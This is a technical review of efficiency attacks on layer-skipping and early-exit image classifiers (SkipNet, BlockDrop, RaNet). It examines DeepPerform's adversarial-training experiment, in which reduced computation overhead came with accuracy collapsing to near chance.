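# Adversarial training against efficiency attacks in layer-skipping and other adaptive-compute networks, and its cost in accuracy

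## Skipping networks, attacks on their cost, and adversarial training

Adaptive-compute networks are neural networks that spend less computation on easy inputs than on hard ones, but slightly altered images can cancel the saving. *DeepPerform* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) retrained five of these networks to resist such images. The retraining reduced the extra computation, but the accuracy of one of the five, an image classifier called SkipNet, fell from 92.34% to 13.67% on ordinary test images.

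The test has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. Adversarial training, the method behind the drop, is a standard defence against a different kind of altered input, one that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Used for that purpose, it usually lowers accuracy, but by much less. The collapse could be an unavoidable result of protecting a network's computational savings, or it could be due to one way of training. Telling which requires knowing how these networks save computation.

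### Networks that leave out layers

An image classifier passes a picture through many layers in sequence, and adding layers generally makes it more accurate. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SkipNet* that doubling the number of layers may add only a few percentage points of accuracy, which suggests that most images do not need the extra layers.

Leaving layers out is possible because of a design called the residual network. Its layers come in blocks, and each block has a shortcut around it. The block computes a correction and adds it to whatever came in:

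yᵢ = fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) + yᵢ₋₁

If fᵢ does not run, yᵢ₋₁ passes unchanged to the next block, which can still use it. To measure how much harm this does, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted one block at a time from a trained 54-block residual network and recorded the error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Deleting a block made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that also shrink the image, where the damage was modest. Deleting any one layer of VGG, an older design without shortcuts, reduced accuracy to chance.

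They attribute this tolerance to the number of routes through the network. Data can go through a block or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes from input to output, and deleting one block closes half of them. VGG has only one route. Error still rose smoothly as more blocks were removed, reaching around 20% with ten of the 54 gone. Removing the same blocks for every image is therefore a poor way to save much computation. A skipping network instead chooses, for each image and each block, whether to run the block or pass its input on.

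SkipNet makes the choice with gates. A gate is a small component that scores a block for the current input and runs the block if the score reaches a threshold, which in SkipNet is 0.5. Write Gᵢ for the gate's decision (1 to run, 0 to skip) and Fᵢ for the whole output of the block, and the rule is

xᵢ₊₁ = Gᵢ(xᵢ) · Fᵢ(xᵢ) + (1 − Gᵢ(xᵢ)) · xᵢ

A gate has to use less computation than it saves. Wang and colleagues tried gates built from convolutional layers, which used 12.5% or 19% as much computation as a block. They also tried a recurrent gate, which is shared by all blocks and carries information from one decision to the next. It used 0.04% as much computation as a block and gave better accuracy.

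Gates are difficult to train because ordinary training adjusts each weight by following a gradient, the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and a yes-or-no decision has no useful slope. One workaround is to let gates take fractional values during training and round them afterwards. A 38-layer SkipNet trained this way reached only 66.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.83% for one whose gates made yes-or-no decisions during training. Wang and colleagues therefore rounded the gate scores when computing the network's output and used the unrounded scores when computing gradients.

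After this supervised stage, a second stage uses reinforcement learning, which samples decisions and makes the rewarded ones more likely, so it doesn't need a gradient through the decision itself. Skipping a block gives a reward proportional to the computation saved, and a coefficient α weighs these rewards against the classification error. The hard gates and the order of the stages both matter. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy at roughly 10%, which is chance. With both stages, the deepest SkipNets cut computation by 50% on CIFAR-10 and by 30% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, while staying within half a percentage point of the full network's accuracy.

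*BlockDrop* (Wu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2017) chooses which blocks to skip all at once, before the main network starts. A small, separate policy network takes the image as input and outputs one probability per block, and these probabilities determine which blocks to keep. (The paper's text calls each probability the likelihood of dropping a block, but its formula makes it the likelihood of keeping one.) In training, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 − (blocks used ÷ total blocks)², and a wrong answer gets a fixed penalty. For a correct answer, the reward is about 0.90 if the network uses 17 of 54 blocks and zero if it uses all 54.

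This training also has to be done in stages. Wu and colleagues first let the policy decide only whether to run the last block, then the last two, and so on towards the front, with the main network's weights frozen. After this stage, a 54-block network reached 75.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using about 20 blocks per image. They then trained the policy and the main network together, and accuracy rose to 93.6% with about 17 blocks, slightly above the full network's 93.2%. Blocks evidently have to adapt to whichever other blocks will run. Making all the decisions in one step also saves time. An image took 10.9 milliseconds, compared with 24.1 for the full network and 29.1 for a variant that decided block by block, whose overhead outweighed the time saved by skipping.

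Skipping is one of several ways to make computation depend on the input. An early-exit network has extra classifiers at intermediate layers and stops at the first one that meets a stopping rule, typically a confidence threshold. Translation, captioning and speech-recognition models produce their output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until they produce a special stop token, so a longer output takes more passes through the model. *SoK* (Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into systems that vary the computation within one pass, the number of passes, or the number of outputs that later stages must process, with object detectors as an example of the last.

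### What one input costs

The usual unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation. It does not depend on the hardware. For a skipping network, Chen and colleagues write the cost of an input as a sum over blocks:

C(x) = W₁g₁(x) + W₂g₂(x) + … + W_N g_N(x)

Here Wᵢ is the number of FLOPs in block i, and gᵢ(x) is 1 if the gate's score for that block passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves out the gates and any layers that always run.

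Take a made-up network of four blocks, each costing 10 million FLOPs, with every threshold at 0.5.

| Block | Score, original image | Runs? | Score, altered image | Runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | yes | 0.80 | yes |
| 2 | 0.45 | no | 0.52 | yes |
| 3 | 0.70 | yes | 0.69 | yes |
| 4 | 0.48 | no | 0.51 | yes |
| Cost | | 20 million | | 40 million |

No score moved by more than 0.07, but the amount of computation doubled. Each gate either runs its block or skips it, so a small increase is enough to switch on a block whose score lies just under the threshold. In a real SkipNet, running block 2 also changes the inputs to the gates of blocks 3 and 4, which can change their decisions.

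In the example, altering the input can't add any more computation once all four blocks run. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, say the same of adaptive classifiers in general, where an attacker can at most force the model to do its full computation. A model that writes until it produces a stop token has no such fixed limit per input, although operators can cap the length of its output.

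Chen and colleagues found that the SkipNet in the retraining experiment used between 195.44 million and 336.99 million FLOPs per CIFAR-10 test image, with an average of 248.62 million. FLOPs only approximate time and energy use, and the approximation is worse for SkipNet than for most networks. Across test images, SkipNet's FLOPs had a correlation with running time of 0.68 on a CPU and 0.48 on a GPU, compared with 0.99 for the best of the other networks.

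### Attacks on cost and attacks on the label

An efficiency attack is a small change to an input that makes a model spend more computation on it. Rathnasuriya and colleagues define it as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise C(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The altered input must also remain valid, so an image, for instance, must have legal pixel values. The limit ε keeps the change small, and Chen and colleagues measured the change in two ways. One limit allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The other limited the combined size of all the pixel changes. Other papers use the terms slowdown, energy-latency or, in *GradAuto* (2022), energy-oriented attacks. The harm is easiest to see in battery life. When Chen and colleagues ran SkipNet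 on a Samsung phone, a charge sufficient for 10,000 original images lasted for only 6,332 perturbed ones.

The older and far more familiar attack has the same form but maximises the classification error, so that the model gives the wrong label. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) tested on early-exit networks whether images that cause misclassification also increase computation, in which case a single defence might work against both attacks. The test required a measure of how well a network uses its exits.

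This metric, called efficacy, is the area under a curve showing the share of test images that have exited by each fraction of the network's full computation. If every image exited after 20% of the full computation, efficacy would be 0.8. If half the images exited at that point and the other half ran to the end, it would be 0.4, and if none exited early, it would be 0. Apart from small errors in estimating the area, efficacy is therefore one minus the average fraction of the full computation that the network uses.

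On CIFAR-10, an early-exit version of VGG-16 had an accuracy of 89% and an efficacy of 0.77. An attack aimed at the labels of all the exits together cut accuracy to 10% but raised efficacy to 0.85. With ResNet-56, a residual network, accuracy fell from 87% to 1% while efficacy rose from 0.52 to 0.82. Efficacy rose because the attack made the early classifiers confident in wrong answers, and the network stops computing once a classifier is confident, whether or not it is correct. However, a label attack aimed only at VGG-16's final output lowered efficacy to 0.55. Evidently, causing mistakes does not reliably slow a network.

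Efficiency attacks need not reduce accuracy, at least by design. Chen and colleagues aim to cause redundant computation, meaning that extra blocks run while the prediction stays correct. In practice, efficiency attacks often reduce accuracy as a side effect, as Hong and colleagues found with their own.

Label robustness is resistance to inputs altered to change the predicted class, and cost robustness is resistance to inputs altered to increase computation. A network can have either without the other. For example, an ordinary network that runs all its layers on every image has perfect cost robustness under the formula above, but may have no label robustness.

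### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has altered, usually alongside unaltered ones. The standard formulation, for labels, comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the classification loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct label, S the set of changes the attacker may make, and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for a given image and weights. Training is the outer minimum, a search for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.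 Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the attack, which takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back within the limit after each one. On CIFAR-10 they took seven steps and let each pixel change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. In the same experiments, from 2017, a network with enough capacity scored 95.2% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. That is a loss of about 8 percentage points, compared with almost 79 for SkipNet. Under a strong attack, the adversarially trained network scored 45.8%. Some of the smaller networks ended up predicting the same class for every image.

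Turning the method against efficiency attacks takes more than putting C in place of L. A network trained only to minimise its worst-case cost could succeed by skipping every block. The training loss therefore has to keep a term for the correct label, and Chen and colleagues add a cost-matching term, which penalises a difference in computation between an altered image and its original. The measure they use to judge the outcome is also a comparison between the two images. They call it I-FLOPs, the percentage by which the attack raises the FLOPs that the same model spends:

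I-FLOPs = (C(x + δ) − C(x)) ÷ C(x) × 100%

In the four-block example it is 100%. Lower looks better, but the figure can fall for a bad reason.

Suppose SkipNet uses its average of 248.62 million FLOPs on an image, an attack raises that by 31% to about 326 million, and retraining reduces the percentage increase (I-FLOPs) to 8%. The defence has worked if the retrained network still uses 248.62 million FLOPs on the original image and now uses only about 269 million on the altered one. But it may instead use 312 million on the original and 337 million on the altered one. The increase is again 8%, yet the network uses a quarter more compute on the original than before, and more on the altered image than it did without the defence. A network that runs every block on every image has an I-FLOPs of exactly 0% but saves no compute. A network that skips every block also has an I-FLOPs of 0%, and it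 would use very little compute but probably be useless.

Efficacy avoids this problem because it measures the compute saved. An early-exit network that never stops early scores 0 on both altered and original images. For a skipping network, a lower I-FLOPs percentage is not enough to show useful robustness to efficiency attacks; the FLOPs on unaltered images are also needed.

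## How attack inputs for skipping networks are computed

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the inputs that the training attack finds, so the attack has to be strong. An attack on labels follows the gradient of the classification loss. The amount of computation a skipping network uses has no useful gradient, because a gate's decision is a step function of its score, which also makes gates hard to train. In the four-block example, raising block 2's score from 0.45 to 0.49 would not change the amount of computation, so an attacker can't use the gradient to choose which pixels to change.

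### A smooth substitute for the gate

Haque (2020), in *ILFO*, got round this by using a network's intermediate outputs as a stand-in for its energy use. In a skipping network the relevant outputs are the gate scores, which change smoothly as the pixels change. Pan, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *GradMDM*, write down a loss of this kind and describe ILFO's as working the same way, except that ILFO sets a separate threshold for each gate. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker minimises

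L = γ · ‖x′ − x‖² − Σᵢ min(sᵢ(x′), τ)

Here x′ is the altered image, sᵢ the score of gate i, τ the threshold and γ a weight. The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second falls as scores rise, but each score counts only up to the threshold, so only raising the scores of closed gates lowers this term. In the four-block example with τ = 0.5, the second term starts at −(0.50 + 0.45 + 0.50 + 0.48) = −1.93 and reaches its minimum of −2 when all four blocks run.

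The attack computes the gradient of L with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. Chen and colleagues allowed ILFO up to 300 rounds, the setting suggested in the ILFO paper, and the attack starts over for each new image. Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, which a defender doing adversarial training has but an outside attacker may not.

Haque reported that ILFO restored up to 100% of the FLOPs that adaptive-compute networks save. Pan and colleagues give lower averages of 84.3% for SkipNet on CIFAR-10 and 81.4% on ImageNet. These are percentages of the savings, and the corresponding increases in total computation are smaller. According to *GradAuto*, a SkipNet with only the supervised training stage saved 15.08% of the full network's computation, so restoring all of it raises FLOPs by just under 18%. With the reinforcement-learning stage, the saving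 was 29.94%, and restoring it all would raise FLOPs by about 43%.

### Producing the change in one pass

Hundreds of rounds per image are expensive if the attack has to supply a whole training set. DeepPerform, the attack that Chen and colleagues built, does most of the work beforehand. It trains a second network, the generator, which takes an image and outputs the change to add to it. The generator shrinks the image to a smaller grid with more channels, passes it through four residual blocks, and expands the result back to the original size. Its training loss has three parts:

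L = L_GAN + α · L_adv + β · L_per

L_GAN, the realism term, comes from a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered images from originals while the generator learns to make it fail. L_adv, the computation term, is the squared difference between the FLOPs the target network uses on the altered image and the FLOPs it would use if every block ran. L_per penalises the size of the change. Chen and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.001 because the size term was about a thousand times larger than the computation term. After training, they clip each change to the permitted limit.

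As printed, the cost term still contains the gates' step function, which would give the generator no gradient, so the training code presumably uses a smooth substitute here too. The loss also has no term for the correct label, so the generator isn't trained to keep the prediction correct.

The generator took less than 0.01 seconds per image, against 27.67 to 176.9 seconds for ILFO, depending on the network. Including the time to train the generator, ILFO was faster for fewer than about 200 images, but took five times as long for 1,000 SkipNet images. The exact ratio probably depends as much on code and hardware as on the two methods. Pan and colleagues timed ILFO at 2.1 seconds per image on SkipNet, also with 300 rounds, on a newer graphics card and with 49 times as many pixels per image.

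The time it takes to compute each attack input matters for adversarial training. Altering each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images once, one at a time, would take 16 days at 27.67 seconds per image, 29 hours at 2.1 seconds, and less than nine minutes at 0.01 seconds. Proper adversarial training repeats this on every pass through the data.

The generator was also the stronger attack on SkipNet. When no pixel could change by more than 0.03, it raised FLOPs by 31.14% on average, compared with 6.43% for ILFO. Under the limit on the combined change, the generator raised them by 31.30% and ILFO by 20.34%. ILFO was stronger on BlockDrop, at 48.44% against the generator's 38.39%. The generator was stronger on the three other networks. The reported averages for BlockDrop and two of these three should be treated with caution, because they are identical to two decimals under both limits even though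 Chen and colleagues trained a separate generator for each limit.

Running time rose less than FLOPs did. On a small Nvidia board for embedded devices, SkipNet took 25% to 31% longer on the CPU but 12% to 14% longer on the GPU.

A single-pass generator can't test whether its change to an image increases the network's computation, and some changes reduce it. Of 1,000 images altered to attack SkipNet under the per-pixel limit, 158 needed less computation than the originals, compared with only seven under the combined limit.

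That combined limit is a surprisingly loose Euclidean length of 10, and the changes made for SkipNet averaged 9.48. If this is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the per-pixel limit, a change of 9.48 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by 0.17, or about 44 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file, which would be easy to see. Hong and colleagues allowed a length of only 0.35 on the same dataset. Chen and colleagues describe their changes as unnoticeable, which would be more plausible if they measured the length after rescaling the pixel values, as image classifiers often do.

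### Gradients that spike and gradients that conflict

ILFO's loss supplies the missing gradient, but that gradient is hard to use. *GradAuto* traces part of the difficulty to the gradient's uneven size. The gradient can jump when a gate opens and its block joins the computation. Gate scores also usually come from a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is 0.25 in the middle but only 0.0066 at an input of −5, so a firmly closed gate passes back almost no gradient. GradAuto divides the loss by the length of its gradient, which keeps the steps even.

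The other difficulty is that a change to the input that opens one gate can close another. ILFO's loss does not prevent this because it ignores gates that are already open, and plots of the scores show gates switching back and forth from one round to the next. Simply adding the open gates to the loss does not help, since the attack then works partly to raise scores that are already above the threshold, which adds no computation.

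GradAuto instead computes two directions. Write g_C for the change to the image that raises the scores of the closed gates, and g_F for the one that raises the scores of the open gates. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, GradAuto removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g_C − (⟨g_C, g_F⟩ ÷ ‖g_F‖²) · g_F

For a two-pixel image, let g_C be (3, −1) and g_F be (0, 1). Darkening the second pixel would raise the scores of the closed gates but lower those of the open ones. The corrected direction is (3, 0), which leaves the second pixel unchanged.

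GradMDM, which has the same first author, keeps this correction but handles size differently. Suppose two closed gates have scores of 0.45 and 0.20, and the permitted change to the image can raise scores by only 0.06 in total. ILFO's loss gives both gates equal weight, so an even split would raise the scores to 0.48 and 0.23, and neither block would run. GradMDM raises each score in the loss to the fourth power, which makes the push on a gate proportional to the cube of its score. The first gate's score then rises about 11 times as much as the second's, to roughly 0.505, and the gate opens.

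The table gives the share of SkipNet's saved FLOPs that each attack restored. The ILFO figures come from Pan and colleagues, and "with RL" marks SkipNets that also went through the reinforcement-learning stage.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, with RL | ImageNet, with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILFO | 84.3% | 81.4% | 5.2% | 49.6% |
| *GradAuto* | 100% | 100% | not reported | 88.9% |
| GradMDM | 99.1% | 99.3% | 30.0% | 73.4% |

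Most of the gain comes from controlling the size of the gradient. On the ImageNet SkipNet with RL, *GradAuto* reports 46.9% for ILFO, 52.3% after correcting only the gradient's direction, 86.9% after correcting only its size, and 88.9% after correcting both. GradMDM is newer but does not look stronger. GradAuto still restored 87.0% when its images were about as close to the originals as GradMDM's. Pan and colleagues did not run the two attacks side by side.

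SkipNets trained with the reinforcement-learning stage were much harder to attack, especially on CIFAR-10. They also save the most computation, so a successful attack can increase their computation the most. If such a network saves about half of the full computation, an attack that undoes 30% of the saving raises FLOPs by 30%. This is close to the increase DeepPerform achieved on CIFAR-10 with far larger changes to the image.

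GradMDM also shows that an attacker can choose whether to harm accuracy. Without a classification term in its loss, the attack cut SkipNet's ImageNet accuracy from 77.5% to 36.2%. With the term added, accuracy stayed at 77.5% and the attack still restored 99.3% of the computation that skipping had saved. Training images generated without such a term, as in DeepPerform, may therefore cause misclassification as well as extra computation.

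### The lagged gradient

Opening or closing a gate also makes the gradient out of date. An attacker computes the gradient for the blocks that run on the current image, but changing the image may change which blocks run. The gradient then no longer matches the network that processes the new image. In *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks*, Tao, Duan and colleagues (2022) called this the lagged gradient and measured its effect on label attacks.

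Let H(F) be the output of a block whose input is F, and o the gate's decision, 1 or 0. The usual calculation treats o as a constant:

∂F′/∂x = o · ∂H(F)/∂x + (1 − o) · ∂F/∂x

If the block is off, o is 0 and its contents have no influence on the gradient, even if a tiny change to the image would switch it on. Tao and colleagues let o vary with the image, which adds one more term:

(∂o/∂x) · (H(F) − F)

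This term combines how sensitive the gate is to each pixel with how much difference running the block would make. Since o is a step function, the attack replaces it with a sigmoid of the gate's raw score, whose steepness is tuned.

The correction helps most when the attacker takes a single large step. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, a one-step attack reduced SkipNet's accuracy from 93.30% to 11.76% without the correction and to 6.52% with it. About 12% of the skippable layers changed state. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 8, accuracy fell to 15.33% without the correction and to 5.25% with it. With a limit of 1, the two ImageNet results were nearly equal, at 10.14% and 10.09%. Tao and colleagues varied the steepness between attack settings, so the corrected attack had an extra parameter to tune.

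Attacks with many small steps gain much less from the correction, presumably because they recompute the gradient after every step, so it is never far out of date. With 100 steps and freedom to change every pixel, the corrected and uncorrected attacks both succeeded against SkipNet on every CIFAR-10 image. When Tao and colleagues allowed changes to only 5% of the pixels, the correction raised the success rate by about one percentage point or less, for example from 51.20% to 52.21% for projected gradient descent.

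The benefit for efficiency attacks is uncertain. ILFO and its successors already include the gate scores in their loss, which provides part of the missing information. But a late gate's score depends on which earlier blocks run, and a gradient that treats those decisions as fixed will miss some ways to raise that score. Tao and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of layers that changed state, but not whether computation increased.

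### Inputs made on a different network

An attacker without access to a SkipNet's weights can compute inputs on another model, and these may also work on the SkipNet. Hong and colleagues tested this with DeepSloth, their attack on early-exit networks. DeepSloth lowers the confidence of the intermediate classifiers so that the network does not stop early. They computed the inputs on an early-exit network and gave them to a SkipNet trained on CIFAR-10, which has gates but no intermediate classifiers. The SkipNet's computational saving fell from about 50% to 32%, and its accuracy fell from about 94% to 37%.

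The network's FLOPs rose from 50% to 68% of the full computation, a relative increase of 36%. DeepPerform achieved a smaller increase, 31.14%, under the same per-pixel limit with a generator trained on SkipNet itself. The comparison is rough because the two SkipNets may differ, but it suggests that DeepPerform's increase was somewhat below the largest possible.

Hong and colleagues infer that the two ways of saving computation have more in common than researchers had known. A simpler possible explanation is that SkipNet's gates run more blocks on any image that is hard to recognise. The inputs clearly damaged the features SkipNet relies on. A label attack on the same SkipNet would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

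Between more similar networks, attack inputs keep much of their effect but work less well than a direct attack. Pan and colleagues found that ImageNet inputs computed on a SkipNet trained without reinforcement learning restored 42.5% of the computation saved by the SkipNet trained with it, compared with 73.4% for a direct attack. Inputs computed on the SkipNet trained with reinforcement learning restored 53.1% of the savings of the other, compared with 99.3% for a direct attack.

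### Training on a weak or fixed attack

A weak attack can make a network look safer than it is. Under the same per-pixel limit, ILFO raised SkipNet's FLOPs by 6.43%, while DeepPerform raised them by 31.14%. Someone who tested only with ILFO might conclude that there was little to fix, and training on ILFO's inputs would do little to teach the network to resist DeepPerform's.

The weakness of a fixed attack is that it can become outdated as the network's weights change. Mądry and colleagues generate each batch of altered images by attacking the current weights. Chen and colleagues instead retrained their networks on the outputs of the DeepPerform generator, and they do not mention updating the generator as the weights changed or running a new attack on the retrained networks. A generator fitted to the original SkipNet exploits that network's gates. Retraining changes the gates, so the generator's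 outputs may no longer be the inputs that trigger extra computation. The measured increase in FLOPs can then fall even though other image changes of the same size still switch on blocks that would otherwise be skipped.

Even a fresh attack can be misleading if it relies on gradients. Retraining might push the scores of closed gates far down the flat part of the sigmoid, where the slope is tiny. The attack would then stall even if a permitted change to the image could open those gates. Normalising the gradient, as GradAuto does, helps, and so does starting from inputs computed on another network.

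Few results exist for stronger attacks. Pan and colleagues report that, on the ImageNet SkipNet with RL, adversarial training reduced the share of saved computation that GradMDM restored from 73.4% to 39.2%. They do not say which attack generated the training images, and they do not report the trained network's accuracy or FLOPs on unaltered images. The training may therefore have greatly reduced accuracy, or the trained network may have skipped less computation on unaltered images, leaving less for the attack to restore.

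## The retraining experiment on SkipNet and four other image classifiers

Chen and colleagues designed DeepPerform as a testing tool to help developers find inputs that waste computation before deploying a network. The retraining experiment is a short addition near the end of their 2022 article. They wanted to know whether two standard remedies for inputs that cause misclassification would also work on inputs that cause extra computation. The remedies were adversarial training and a detector that screens inputs before the network processes them.

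### The five networks

The experiment covers five pairings of a network with a dataset. Two pairings use networks that skip blocks, SkipNet and BlockDrop, both trained on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues downloaded the trained weights for these from the developers' websites. The other three pairings use early-exit networks. RaNet (Resolution Adaptive Network) starts with a coarse version of the image and moves on to finer ones only if its confidence is still too low. DeepShallow, their name for the Shallow-Deep Network, is a conventional classifier with extra exits added partway through. They trained RaNet and one DeepShallow on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and a second DeepShallow on SVHN, a set of house-number digits from Google Street View.

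Early-exit networks have larger savings for an attack to remove. RaNet uses 31.50 million FLOPs on the CIFAR-100 test image that needs the least computation and 188.68 million on the one that needs the most, so moving an image from the shortest path to the longest raises its FLOPs by 499%. With the exit threshold at its standard value of 0.5, the largest increase that Chen and colleagues recorded for RaNet was 498.99%, so the attack did this to at least one image. SkipNet's most demanding test image needs only 1.7 times as much computation as its least demanding. An increase of 35% is therefore small for RaNet but would be large for SkipNet.

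### The loss function

Chen and colleagues retrained each network on its original training images together with the versions that DeepPerform's generator had altered. With C for the number of FLOPs, as before, the loss is

L = ℓ(C(x′), C(x)) + β · [ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x′), y)]

Here x is a training image, x′ the altered version, y the correct label, f(x) the network's prediction and ℓ a measure of error.

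The cost-matching term, ℓ(C(x′), C(x)), penalises any difference between the FLOPs the network uses on the two versions of the image. In the earlier four-block example, the network used 20 million FLOPs on the original image and 40 million on the altered one. Retraining is meant to bring the altered image down to 20 million, but bringing the original up to 40 million would also reduce the term to zero. The loss does not reward a network for skipping blocks or exiting early, though the reinforcement-learning stage of SkipNet's original training did.

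The terms in brackets are classification losses for the original and altered images, weighted equally. The coefficient β sets their combined weight relative to the cost-matching term. Because the loss penalises wrong answers on unaltered images, the collapse in accuracy on unaltered test images is surprising. Mądry and colleagues lost only about 8 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images, even though they trained on altered images alone.

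The training program can't have computed exactly the printed formula, because C has no useful gradient, as in the generator's loss. The program presumably used a smooth substitute, but Chen and colleagues do not say which one. Their definition of C also fits only skipping networks, because it counts a block when the block's score is above the threshold, and in an early-exit network such a score stops the computation. They give no separate formula for RaNet and DeepShallow.

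### Accuracy compared with guessing

The table shows the results, with the accuracy that a program would get by giving the commonest class as its answer to every image.

| Network and dataset | How it saves computation | I-FLOPs before | I-FLOPs after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Always naming the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | skips blocks | 31.30% | 8.07% | 92.34% | 13.67% | 10% |
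| BlockDrop, CIFAR-10 | skips blocks | 38.39% | 15.26% | 91.35% | 10.56% | 10% |
| RaNet, CIFAR-100 | exits early | 182.12% | 35.37% | 65.43% | 6.67% | 1% |
| DeepShallow, CIFAR-100 | exits early | 157.66% | 28.54% | 58.78% | 7.67% | 1% |
| DeepShallow, SVHN | exits early | 228.32% | 38.65% | 94.54% | 18.78% | 19.6% |

Retraining cut I-FLOPs by 60% (BlockDrop) to 83% (DeepShallow on SVHN), but it also lowered accuracy by 51 to 81 percentage points. The early-exit networks, which have no gates that skip blocks, had similarly severe accuracy losses, so the problem is not specific to SkipNet's design.

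The I-FLOPs values before retraining are the averages that Chen and colleagues report for attacks under the combined limit on pixel changes, so the training images probably came from the generators for that limit. Those generators made changes with an average length of about 9.5, which may be easy to see, as calculated earlier for SkipNet.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have equal numbers of test images in every class, so random guessing and always naming one class both average 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. BlockDrop's 10.56% is therefore close to chance, and SkipNet's 13.67% is slightly better. If SkipNet recognised some images and guessed on the rest, it recognised about 4% of the test images.

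The two CIFAR-100 networks have the lowest accuracies in the table, but they also have the lowest chance level. RaNet's 6.67% and DeepShallow's 7.67% are roughly seven and eight times the accuracy of random guessing. By the same calculation, they still recognise about 6% and 7% of the images. Both networks are too inaccurate to use, but they have kept some of what they learned.

DeepShallow on SVHN has the highest accuracy after retraining, 18.78%, but this figure is misleading because the ten digits it classifies are not equally common in house numbers. The digit 1 accounts for 5,099 of the 26,032 test images, or 19.6%, so a program that always answered "1" would be more accurate than the retrained network. Choosing among the ten digits at random would score 10%. The network may be answering "1" to nearly everything, or it may recognise some digits and get most of the others wrong. Counts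 of each answer would show which, but Chen and colleagues report only the overall accuracy.

The accuracies after retraining may also come from a fairly small sample. All five correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 900 (123, 95, 60, 69 and 169). A percentage with two decimals fits this pattern by chance about one time in eleven, and four of the five accuracies before retraining do not fit it. However, averaging nine whole-number percentages would produce the same pattern. With 900 images, guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10% with a standard error of one percentage point. SkipNet would still be above chance, BlockDrop would be indistinguishable from chance, and the SVHN result would be indistinguishable from always answering "1". The collapse in accuracy is still far too large for sampling error to explain.

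Chen and colleagues conclude from the lower I-FLOPs that retraining can help against extra computation, but add that it "may harm model accuracy". This understates the harm to SkipNet, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 14%. If the retrained SkipNet still used its old average of 248.62 million FLOPs per image, it would use about 1,819 million FLOPs for each correct answer, compared with 269 million before retraining. The attack had raised SkipNet's FLOPs by 31%, so on this measure retraining did much more harm than the attack. An ordinary residual network that runs every block has an I-FLOPs of 0% and keeps its normal accuracy, so a developer would have done better to give up skipping.

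The DeepPerform paper also contrasts the result with retraining against label attacks, which it implies does not reduce accuracy in this way. That retraining usually does reduce accuracy, though by much less. The paper's list of contributions includes the detector as a practical use of DeepPerform's images but omits retraining.

### Computation after retraining

Chen and colleagues report the FLOPs per image only for the networks before retraining. Without the figures after retraining, readers cannot tell how much of the fall in I-FLOPs comes from resistance to the attack and how much comes from the retrained networks doing more computation on the original images.

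A small rise in BlockDrop's FLOPs on original images would be enough to explain its reported figure. Before retraining, it used 180.51 million FLOPs on the average test image and 228.27 million on the most expensive one. If the retrained BlockDrop used 198 million on every original image, about 10% more than its old average, an attack that pushed every image up to 228.27 million would raise FLOPs by about 15.3%, which matches the reported figure. In that case, retraining would have raised BlockDrop's starting FLOPs without giving it any resistance to the attack. The same calculation for DeepShallow on SVHN requires a rise of 13%.

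RaNet's average would have to more than triple, from 42 million to 139 million FLOPs, for its reported I-FLOPs of 35.37% to be the most that any attack could cause. A rise that large is possible if training no longer rewards early exits, but RaNet's result is still harder to explain away than BlockDrop's.

Retraining may instead have reduced the computation the networks use. A SkipNet that skipped nearly all its blocks would have little chance of classifying images correctly, and its computation would hardly change under attack. If any of the five networks used exactly the same amount of computation on every image, altered or not, its I-FLOPs would be 0%, which the results rule out.

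### Unreported settings

Chen and colleagues do not report the value of β in the retraining loss. They give a β of 0.001, but only for the generator's loss, where it weights the size of the image change. In the retraining loss, β sets how much classification matters, so it is the first setting anyone repeating the experiment would need.

Even if β were stated, it would mean little without the units of C. If the cost-matching term is a squared difference, as in the generator's loss, then an image on which the attack adds 78 million FLOPs, roughly the average for SkipNet, gives a term of about 6,000 when C is in millions of FLOPs and 0.006 when it is in billions. The usual classification loss is about 2.3 for a network that gives ten classes equal probability. With β set to 1, the cost-matching term would therefore overwhelm the classification losses if C were in millions, but hardly affect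 training if C were in billions.

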